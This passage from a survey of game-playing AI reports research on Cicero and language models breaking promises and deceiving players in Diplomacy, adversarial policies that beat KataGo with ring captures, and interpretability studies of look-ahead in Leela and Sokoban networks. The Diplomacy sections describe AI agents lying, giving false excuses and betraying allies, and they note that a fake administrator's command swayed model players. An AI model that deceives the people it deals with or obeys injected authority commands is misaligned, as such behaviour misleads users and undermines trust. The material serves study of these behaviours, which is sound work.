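| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over sanctioning agents | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |

The best deviator therefore waited until more than four-fifths of the game had passed. People often play Diplomacy in a similar way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal. The agent only checked two numbers each turn. It deviated late because of the thresholds the researchers had chosen using the results of whole games, not because it had spent 80 turns gaining its partners' trust.

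The 53% win rate after a breach doesn't measure how much the breach itself helped, because the agent broke contracts only in positions that already favoured it. Its small overall advantage is a better measure. Punishing offenders also hurts the punisher, and the researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents is not quite stable, because an agent could gain slightly by breaking contracts itself or by leaving the punishment to others.

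### What language added, and how often Cicero broke its word

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much Cicero's success depended on language. They ran 180 games, each between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The most useful form of communication, which allowed only messages about moves, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the true effect may be zero. Playing as France, the easiest power, brought 2.8 more centres than playing as Russia, the middling one.

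This is good evidence that copies of Cicero gain little by talking to each other. It is weaker evidence about games with people, who may respond to messages that another Cicero would mostly ignore.

The researchers also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, which the researchers consider strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. The result suggests that Cicero was stronger than these opponents but doesn't establish that it was stronger than the best players.

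To measure deception, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program that extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the orders that followed. They also asked people to mark messages they thought were lies. To measure persuasion, they recorded each player's planned orders before negotiation and checked whether the player switched to a move another player had suggested.

| | Sent by Cicero | Sent by people |
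|---|---|---|
| Messages to people with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages to Cicero with a broken commitment | about 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Messages that human recipients marked as lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to persuade people that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Attempts to persuade Cicero that succeeded | 7.0% | 8.6% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, but people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They knew that a program was playing, and most could identify it by the end of the game, which may have made them more suspicious. Cicero was also about half as persuasive with people as they were with each other.

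The figures for broken commitments are rough. Only 51% of the messages the detector flagged were real cases, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It looked only for specific moves, so it could not detect a broken promise of general friendship. An honest change of plan counted as a broken commitment if the player didn't mention it. The comparison is therefore evidence that Cicero broke fewer promises about moves, but it does not measure how often Cicero lied about anything else.

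People also marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. They sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero, so the rates were about 5% and 2%. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold grudges. That belief was partly right, because Cicero had no rule for punishing a player who had betrayed it, although its imitation model took past conversations as input.

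### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. In their 2024 survey *AI deception*, Peter Park and colleagues reject that description and give three examples from Cicero's games:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that England had been taken in.
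- Playing Austria, it agreed not to attack Russia and later did so. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design made its messages fit the orders it planned for the current turn, but did much less to prevent other false statements. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, because players often discuss such things in the training data. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem. Cicero's reply about a girlfriend was false, but it probably copied what people write after an absence and was not part of a plan in the game.

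The promise to Russia shows a different gap, because Cicero planned orders only for the current turn. An imitation model predicted the moves for any later turns that its messages mentioned, so a promise of lasting peace reflected what a person might do next and did not commit the planner. Cicero would plan again on the next turn and could attack if the value of doing so had risen.

The North Sea example is harder to reconcile with Meta's description. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero made the arrangement with Germany before it reassured England, so a later change of mind doesn't explain the promise. The filter that compared messages with planned orders may have failed, since it caught only 65% of contradictions in a small test. Another possible explanation is that Cicero was working from different plans when it wrote to Germany and to England, because in fast games a separate machine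 handled the conversation with each player. England would have been misled in either case, but a log of the orders Cicero was planning when it wrote each message could show which explanation is right.

Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who helped develop Cicero, says in Dharna and colleagues that Cicero generally avoided lying about its plans as a matter of strategy, because players who frequently lie lose others' trust. He says that when Cicero was about to betray a player, it usually stopped writing to them. Its language model produced honest messages about the attack, but its filters rejected them because sending them would have hurt Cicero.

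The published design supports most of this account. For each candidate message, Cicero estimated how the recipient's orders would change and how that would affect its own expected score. If the expected scores differed enough, it discarded the three worst of the eight candidates. That step alone would not have stopped Cicero from sending messages altogether, so other filters or the model that controlled when it sent them probably also contributed.

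Zijlstra also says that after making a move an ally would dislike, Cicero often apologised and falsely claimed it had not seen the ally's message in time. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly. He thinks Cicero copied the excuse from people who had been silent for a while.

"Largely honest" therefore fairly describes what Cicero told people about its orders for the current turn, where it broke fewer commitments than they did, but not its promises about later turns, its excuses or its silences. Its developers' technical term "intent" means only a set of planned orders, so it doesn't settle whether Cicero intended to deceive anyone. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a model from Cicero that estimates rewards to flag proposals from others that are likely to be deceptive.

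### Alliances and sacrifices without words

Another Meta program, Diplodocus, plays a version of Diplomacy without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through moves. Zijlstra remembers a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built fleets, which are little threat to Austria, and repeatedly supported his units when they did not need it. He took this as an offer of friendship and began to cooperate, but when he left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately attacked.

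The useless support moves could have been a deliberate trap. But Diplodocus learned partly from human games, where players use such moves to show friendship. It could have copied the signal while cooperation looked best, then attacked once Zijlstra's defences were down. One remembered game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would compare how often Diplodocus sends friendly signals before an attack with how often it sends them when no attack follows.

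Zijlstra also recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its whole homeland, the only place where it could build new units, and moved into territory that was easier to defend. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position. He has since become more willing to give up home centres when under attack. He still avoids the opening that Diplodocus used as Germany, which depends on France not attacking, even though he suspects it would improve his average result. People who want consistent results may reject a risk that a program trained on expected score accepts.

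### Language models that make and break promises

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. Each model they tested played France against six copies of a smaller model.

For four of the models, they measured how often France broke its promises over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in the messages, and another checked them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall rate, at 35.2%, and Kimi K2 the highest, at 51.2%. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

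| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 49.3% | 34.1% | 28.7% |
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 29.9% | 25.3% | 23.2% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues call these figures betrayal rates and suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence could produce much of the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it has to give a correct order at the right time. The measure counts a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models often gave invalid support orders. The judge was also inconsistent, as repeated checks of the same messages agreed only 84% of the time.

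Broken promises not to attack are better evidence of betrayal, because a model is less likely to attack someone by accident. Kimi K2 broke nearly half of its promises not to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke fewer than a fifth. Kimi K2 also promised joint attacks more often, but this doesn't explain its higher overall rate of broken promises, which would still be about 48% if it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

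In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told models playing Turkey to win over powers that all regarded Turkey as an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 31% for a fake administrator's command to obey. All the recipients were copies of Mistral Small, so other models might be harder to fool. The researchers also instructed the models playing Turkey to lie, so the experiment doesn't show how readily models choose to do so.

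The software gives each model a private diary for recording its strategy, which could help separate betrayal from incompetence. If a model writes that it will attack Italy and then promises Italy peace, the false promise is hard to explain as a mistaken order. Comparing entries over many turns could also show whether a model plans a betrayal in advance, which checking only the next set of orders cannot show.

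## Superhuman Go programs that misjudge large groups, 2022 to 2026

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does, and in ordinary games it is stronger than any human player. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program only to find KataGo's mistakes, and it beats KataGo by capturing a large ring of its stones. In these games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

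### How a ring of stones dies

In Go, stones of one colour on neighbouring points of the grid form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once.

In the attack, KataGo's stones form a group that loops round and joins up with itself, with a few enemy stones inside. The ring is large but doesn't have two eyes. The attacker slowly surrounds it from outside and then fills its liberties. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, with KataGo playing Black:

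1. The attacker opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20 the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, meaning that it can't avoid capture.
3. From move 74 the attacker uses these stones to help surround the black stones around them. Over more than 100 moves, the black stones become an isolated ring.
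4. At move 189 the attacker closes the last way out. Until then, a single black move would have saved the ring and kept a huge lead.

Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

The attacker gives up most of the board and wins with a capture more than 100 moves later, which resembles a very long sacrifice. The attack works only because KataGo makes the mistake of not saving its ring, and the attacker loses to a player who does save it. KataGo's estimate can lag well behind the position, as AlphaGo's did after Lee Sedol's 78th move. In one game against a human attacker, a version of KataGo played on for dozens of moves after its ring could no longer be saved.

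### An attacker that loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The attacker learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's internal parameters.

An untrained attacker would lose every game to a strong version of KataGo, so training began against an early, weak version that played without search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or to one that searched more. Training took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

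The first attacker used a different trick: it got KataGo to pass at the wrong moment, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this and trained a new attacker, which learned the ring strategy.

They measured KataGo's search in visits, which are roughly the simulations it runs before a move. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. These are the results against KataGo without the added rule:

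| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Searching 10 million visits takes more than an hour a move on a fast home computer, far more search than KataGo would normally use. The attacker used only 600 visits a move, and giving it more didn't help. Its network had learned which positions lead to the capture, so it could set a trap lasting most of the game without searching deeply.

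The attacker is otherwise a poor player. A member of the research team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked as a novice. There it still used KataGo's network to predict people's replies, which put it at some disadvantage, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that his team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, also lists six wins in nine games against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program. The weakness therefore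 doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on one program.

Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### What more search can repair

Wang and colleagues tested whether more search could correct the mistake, using ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

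The finished attacker set deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the ring died an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to save it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move. Given a billion visits for each position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

With 100 legal moves in each position, there are 10^16 possible sequences of eight moves. KataGo can examine only a tiny fraction of them, and it relies on its network to choose which. If the network rates the ring as safe, every line that stops before the capture adds another favourable estimate, so the search is unlikely to concentrate on the few moves that would save the ring. This is probably why the horizon effect that Berliner described in early chess programs can persist even with a billion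 visits.

### Training against the attack

In December 2022 Wu set about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never beat KataGo when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the one Wu used in later versions of KataGo. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. This program played at about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

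They then trained new attackers against each defended program. These are the results for the most successful attackers that used rings:

| Defended program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program | no figure | 78% |

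The KataGo rows for December 2023 and May 2024 involve different attackers, so KataGo didn't necessarily get worse between those dates. Each attacker needed no more than 13% of the computing power used to train its target. The attacker for the transformer program used more than four times as much computing power as its target, so that result shows the program has a weakness, but not that the weakness can be exploited with little computing power.

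The nine rounds of training also seem to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since the original version won 66% of its games against the defended one at 4,096 visits. After each round, KataGo could beat the attackers it had trained against, but not the next one. But people can defend against the various ring attacks in much the same way, by capturing the small group inside before the ring dies.

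Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might work better. AlphaStar's league is one example, but they did not test such a league in Go.

According to the update log of KataGo's training project, volunteers were still generating self-play games in 2026, and the project added strong new networks in March and April of that year. The log contains no mention of rings. The project rates its networks only by playing them against one another, so a higher rating is no evidence that a network has learned to defend a ring. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it remains an open question whether the 2026 networks are vulnerable.

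### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu proposed an explanation in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties to the total it receives from one side.

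This works for a line of stones, because the total stops growing at the end of the line. A ring has no end, so the total keeps growing. Suppose a ring has 20 stones and four liberties. After 20 steps, the total reaching a stone from one side is 4, which is correct. After 40 steps, the count has gone round twice and the total is 8, so a ring that is about to die could look safe.

A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn anything more complicated. He was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. In his tests, the error disappeared when he broke the ring and left the rest of the fight unchanged.

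But miscounted liberties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because hand-written code already supplies KataGo's network with liberty counts. In comments on Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Wu suggests that the same double counting affects eyes. If the network counted part of an eye several times, it could treat the ring as having two eyes and being permanently safe.

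Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's internal activity. Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The researchers compared positions with a ring to nearly identical positions where a change of one or two stones had broken it. At layer 26, two or three channels changed across the whole board. Channels in earlier layers did not change in the same way. When the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a version trained on rings.

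This is good evidence that those channels respond to rings, but not that they cause the error. Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may begin earlier in the network.

The transformer program still loses rings even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, which counts against part of Wu's explanation. The shortage of examples in self-play remains a plausible cause. In a later discussion, *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that fights around rings vary greatly with the ring's size, its eyes and the groups near it. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over to them. Training on some rings can therefore leave many others that a new attacker can exploit.

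That discussion also covers an attack with a different cause. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that got the December 2023 KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo could not recapture as it normally would, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer attributes this to the error being only two or three moves deep, so search can correct it more easily.

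### Ladders

Go programs had trouble with long sequences well before the ring attack. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a group that has a single liberty. The defender adds a stone to escape, the attacker threatens again, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board. The attacker captures the group if the ladder reaches the edge, but if it runs into one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes and the attacker is usually left in a terrible position.

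A ladder can take about 60 moves to work through, as xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders*. A person can follow the diagonal by eye, but Go programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of search visits. Wu solved the problem in KataGo by adding hand-written code that works out ladders for the network.

Leela Zero doesn't have this help, so Du used it to study what a network can learn about ladders by itself. She created 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. Without search, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one.

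To find out how the network distinguished the positions, Du ran it on a board without a breaker but replaced some of its internal activity with activity from the board that had one. Replacing a single channel in the first five blocks of layers produced 79.9% of the full effect on the ladder move, measured in log probability. Information can travel only two points in each of those blocks, so the network detected the breaker about as early as it could. This looks more like recognising a stone in the ladder's path than playing out the moves one by one. But Du tested only simple ladders running in one direction, and how the network forms this signal remains largely unexplained.

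Her experiment changed the channel and measured the effect, so it is stronger evidence of a cause than the comparison of ring positions. The same method could test whether the channels at layer 26 make KataGo misjudge rings.

### How far ahead a value function can judge

A ladder can take much longer to play out than the capture of a ring, which may be only eight moves away when KataGo misses its last chance. Yet Leela Zero's network can judge simple ladders, while Wu found that it badly misjudges rings, most likely because ladders are common in Go and large rings are rare. The accuracy of a learned value function may therefore depend less on how many moves away the payoff is than on whether self-play has produced enough similar positions. AlphaZero could learn about shut-in kings from its training games, but KataGo had few chances to learn about rings through self-play.

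Long sequences can still cause problems on their own. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can always win with a simple plan. Black has several separate groups. Whenever White plays between two of them, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any pair. Once all the groups are connected, Black captures a large white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The researchers suspect this is because Black must answer a long series of threats, and one missed reply can lose the game.

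A weaker program can sometimes be safer against this kind of attack. Partway through its training, the attacker often won by trapping large groups that were not always rings. It began to lose more often to an early version of KataGo while beating later ones, all playing without search. Wang and colleagues think the early version escaped because it often made defensive moves when far ahead, even when other moves would have gained more points. It probably didn't detect the trap. The later versions rated their groups as safe and played elsewhere.

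## Networks that play without search, 2024 to 2026: do they still sacrifice and look ahead

AlphaZero and KataGo combine a network with search, so their games don't show how much the network can do by itself. Researchers can test this by letting a chess network choose moves without search, as DeepNash does in Stratego. If the network then gives up a knight and checkmates on its next move, it may have computed the opponent's reply and the mate, or just matched the position to a type in which giving up the knight usually works.

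### How well networks play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to imitate Stockfish. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, estimates the chance of winning after each legal move without trying out any replies, and plays the move with the highest estimate.

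This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them from memory.

The network's rating was 2299 against other programs, compared with 2895 against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, or that the two ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games. Its training data gave a mate in three and a mate in five the same value, 100%, and the network had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish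 choose among the network's top five moves when all of them scored above 99%. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from Stockfish in games that were already won.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela on the same puzzles, with and without search:

| Program | Policy output alone | Value output alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
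| Leela | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

A program that plays from the value output alone has to evaluate the position after each legal move, so it already looks one ply ahead. The policy output is a stricter test of play without search because it rates all the moves in a single pass through the network. Using its policy output, Leela solves almost 90% of puzzles, and many of those solutions are sacrifices.

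*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes networks built for playing strength. One of its examples is a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can draw because the opponent cannot break through. The network found the only drawing move and rated the position as a draw. Recognising the pattern may work better than calculation here, since a search can try many moves without reaching an obvious draw.

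### Looking for future moves inside Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a 15-layer version of Leela's policy network. Each layer has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which represents the network's activity there. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a smaller network doesn't.

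In one of the chosen puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White's rook then goes to h4 and gives checkmate on the third ply of the solution. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the first and second ply end on the same square, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The share was 47% before the selection.

The researchers first tested whether the network uses information about the third ply. As Du had done with ladders in Go, they replaced some of the network's activity with activity from a slightly different board, such as one with a piece added or removed. The change to the board strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They replaced the activity for one square in one layer at a time and measured how much less likely Leela became to choose the right move.

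In layer 10, replacing the activity for the square where the third ply ends (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares in each puzzle was, on average, only enough to cut 50% to about 37%.

The researchers next cut connections between squares. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another, and each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In one head, a single weight controls how much information passes from the square of the third ply to the square of the first. Setting it to zero lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

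Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. When the third ply was a rook move, the researchers blocked information from leaving the rook's future square through the "rook heads". Across all piece types, this kind of blocking had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network therefore seems to use what the rook could do from h4 when it rates the knight move.

Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the destination square of the third ply from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. The probe alone shows only that the information is present, but the other two tests show that the network uses it.

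Together, the three tests are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions where they expected to find look-ahead, and followed only one line of play in each. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

### How far the look-ahead reaches

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh ply, the player's own third and fourth moves. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead. For the seventh ply, their accuracy was low but still better than for a random network.

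The head that carries information back from the third ply also seems to carry it back from the fifth. It responded to the same pattern of destination squares whether the pattern came early or late in the solution, which suggests a general method rather than a separate rule for each distance.

Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disturbing the square of the third ply in the line starting with one move often made the network more likely to choose the other, which is some evidence that it weighs alternatives.

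Cruz cautions that these tests can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two may overlap. A network could learn a pattern such as "a pawn captures here, the file opens, and a rook gives mate there" and apply it on many different squares. Because the pattern contains the next few moves, a network that recognised it would also be working out the payoff a short way ahead.

### A knight sacrifice, layer by layer

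*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which Elias Sandmann and two colleagues posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, examines how the same network's move probabilities change from layer to layer. To get the probabilities at each layer, the researchers switched off everything the later layers would add and passed the result to the policy output.

In one puzzle, Black gives check by moving a knight to g3. White's h-pawn captures it, which opens the file for a black rook to give checkmate on h6. The layers are numbered from 0:

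| Read after | Knight to g3 (the sacrifice) | Rook to h6 | Queen to g1 | Highest-rated move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, before layer 0 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 9.2% | Queen to f2 |
| Layer 4 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | Queen captures on b2 |
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | 2.6% | 22.7% | Knight to g3 |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | 9.4% | 49.0% | Queen to g1 |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | 51.7% | 2.7% | Rook to h6 |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | 9.6% | 2.1% | Knight to g3 |
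| Final output | 87.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% | Knight to g3 |

The early layers favour captures. By layer 9 the highest-rated move is a queen check that loses the queen for nothing. At layer 12 it is the rook move to h6, which gives mate only if the sacrifice is played first. In the final output it is the sacrifice.

Each row of the table shows only what the output would be if the remaining layers did nothing. The network chooses a move only at the end, so the table doesn't show a train of thought.

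### Sacrifices that the last layers reject

In many other puzzles, the right move ranks first after some middle layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. In the set of 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

They then collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from a larger database, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. Of these, 87% involve a sacrifice. In 68%, the network chose a quiet move instead.

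A middle layer might have picked the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead. They found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes found the third ply in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles and 90% of solved ones.

They also tested puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut the single attention weight that Jenner and colleagues had studied, the right move lost first place in 30% of these puzzles, compared with 10% when they cut all the head's other weights. Look-ahead was therefore necessary in some of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because the information can also travel by other routes, but the test doesn't show that look-ahead produced the right move in most of them.

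The network's value output usually gives a high chance of winning only after the sacrifice has been played. The average estimate is 21.6% before the move, with a draw the most likely result, and 75.6% after the right move. In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, the estimate is higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. Given the low average before the move, this difference probably doesn't mean that the network had already rated the position as winning when it chose the wrong move.

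The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was making the network rank sacrifices lower. Using measures from an old version of Stockfish, they found that later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activity after layer 13 in the direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding a few used to choose the size of the shift. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

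This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the preference overrides a solution the network has already found, because the same shift also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles often reward checks, captures and sacrifices, so a general push towards aggression should help solve them. The researchers tested this explanation and found that three of their four safety-related measures worked better than their link with such moves would predict.

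Caution may still be right in most positions. The last layer, where most of the forgotten solutions disappear, also makes the network much stronger. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in a newer Leela network. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature that detects one of White's own pawns near its king, the probability rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network had overrated the need to defend. This evidence comes from a single position,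 but it supports much the same diagnosis as the earlier study, which used a different method.

### Why the training target is not to blame

Leela's policy output, like AlphaZero's, is trained to match the results of a search. If that search had undervalued the sacrifices, the network would have been trained to undervalue them too. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests this by running the training search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle.

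The search gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its simulations, and more simulations than any other move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network alone gave that move a median probability of 15.9%. If these positions had come up in training, they would have pushed the network towards the right move. The researchers think that they most likely never did, and that the network applied a pattern learned from ordinary positions to ones where it didn't fit. They therefore attribute the error to the network rather than its training target, although the choice of training positions presumably matters too.

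KataGo's trouble with rings probably has a similar cause, since large rings are rare in self-play. But search corrects Leela's error far more easily. KataGo could still choose a losing move after a billion visits, while Leela's full engine plays the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to searching 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048.

The value outputs probably explain the difference. Leela's usually rates the position as winning one ply after the sacrifice, so the search only has to try the move. KataGo's often rates a doomed ring of stones as safe until just before the capture.

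### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve many moves later. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search and no model of how the boxes move (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

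Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate. In some examples, the network first formed a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one.

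The researchers also changed the plans directly. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and it normally took the short one. They then altered the network's internal activity to mark the short path as unused and the first square of the long path as the agent's next direction. Making this change in the third layer caused the agent to solve the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. A similar test on a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

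When the researchers changed the predicted route, the agent followed the new one. This is more direct evidence of a plan than the attempts to predict OpenAI Five's next targets from its memory. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the parts of such a network that build the route step by step.

The Sokoban network updates its memory three times before each action and carries that memory to the next step, so it can improve a plan as it goes, while Leela's network has to start again at every move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network of a more conventional design. But Sokoban has no opponent, so the agent needs to find only one route that works and doesn't have to plan for an opponent's replies.

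### Forced lines and slow sacrifices

Most of the sacrifices in these chess studies are sham sacrifices in Spielmann's sense, because they lead to checkmate or win back the material within a few forced moves. The filters favoured such sacrifices by keeping only puzzles that had one clearly best line and in which the smaller network could easily predict the opponent's first reply.

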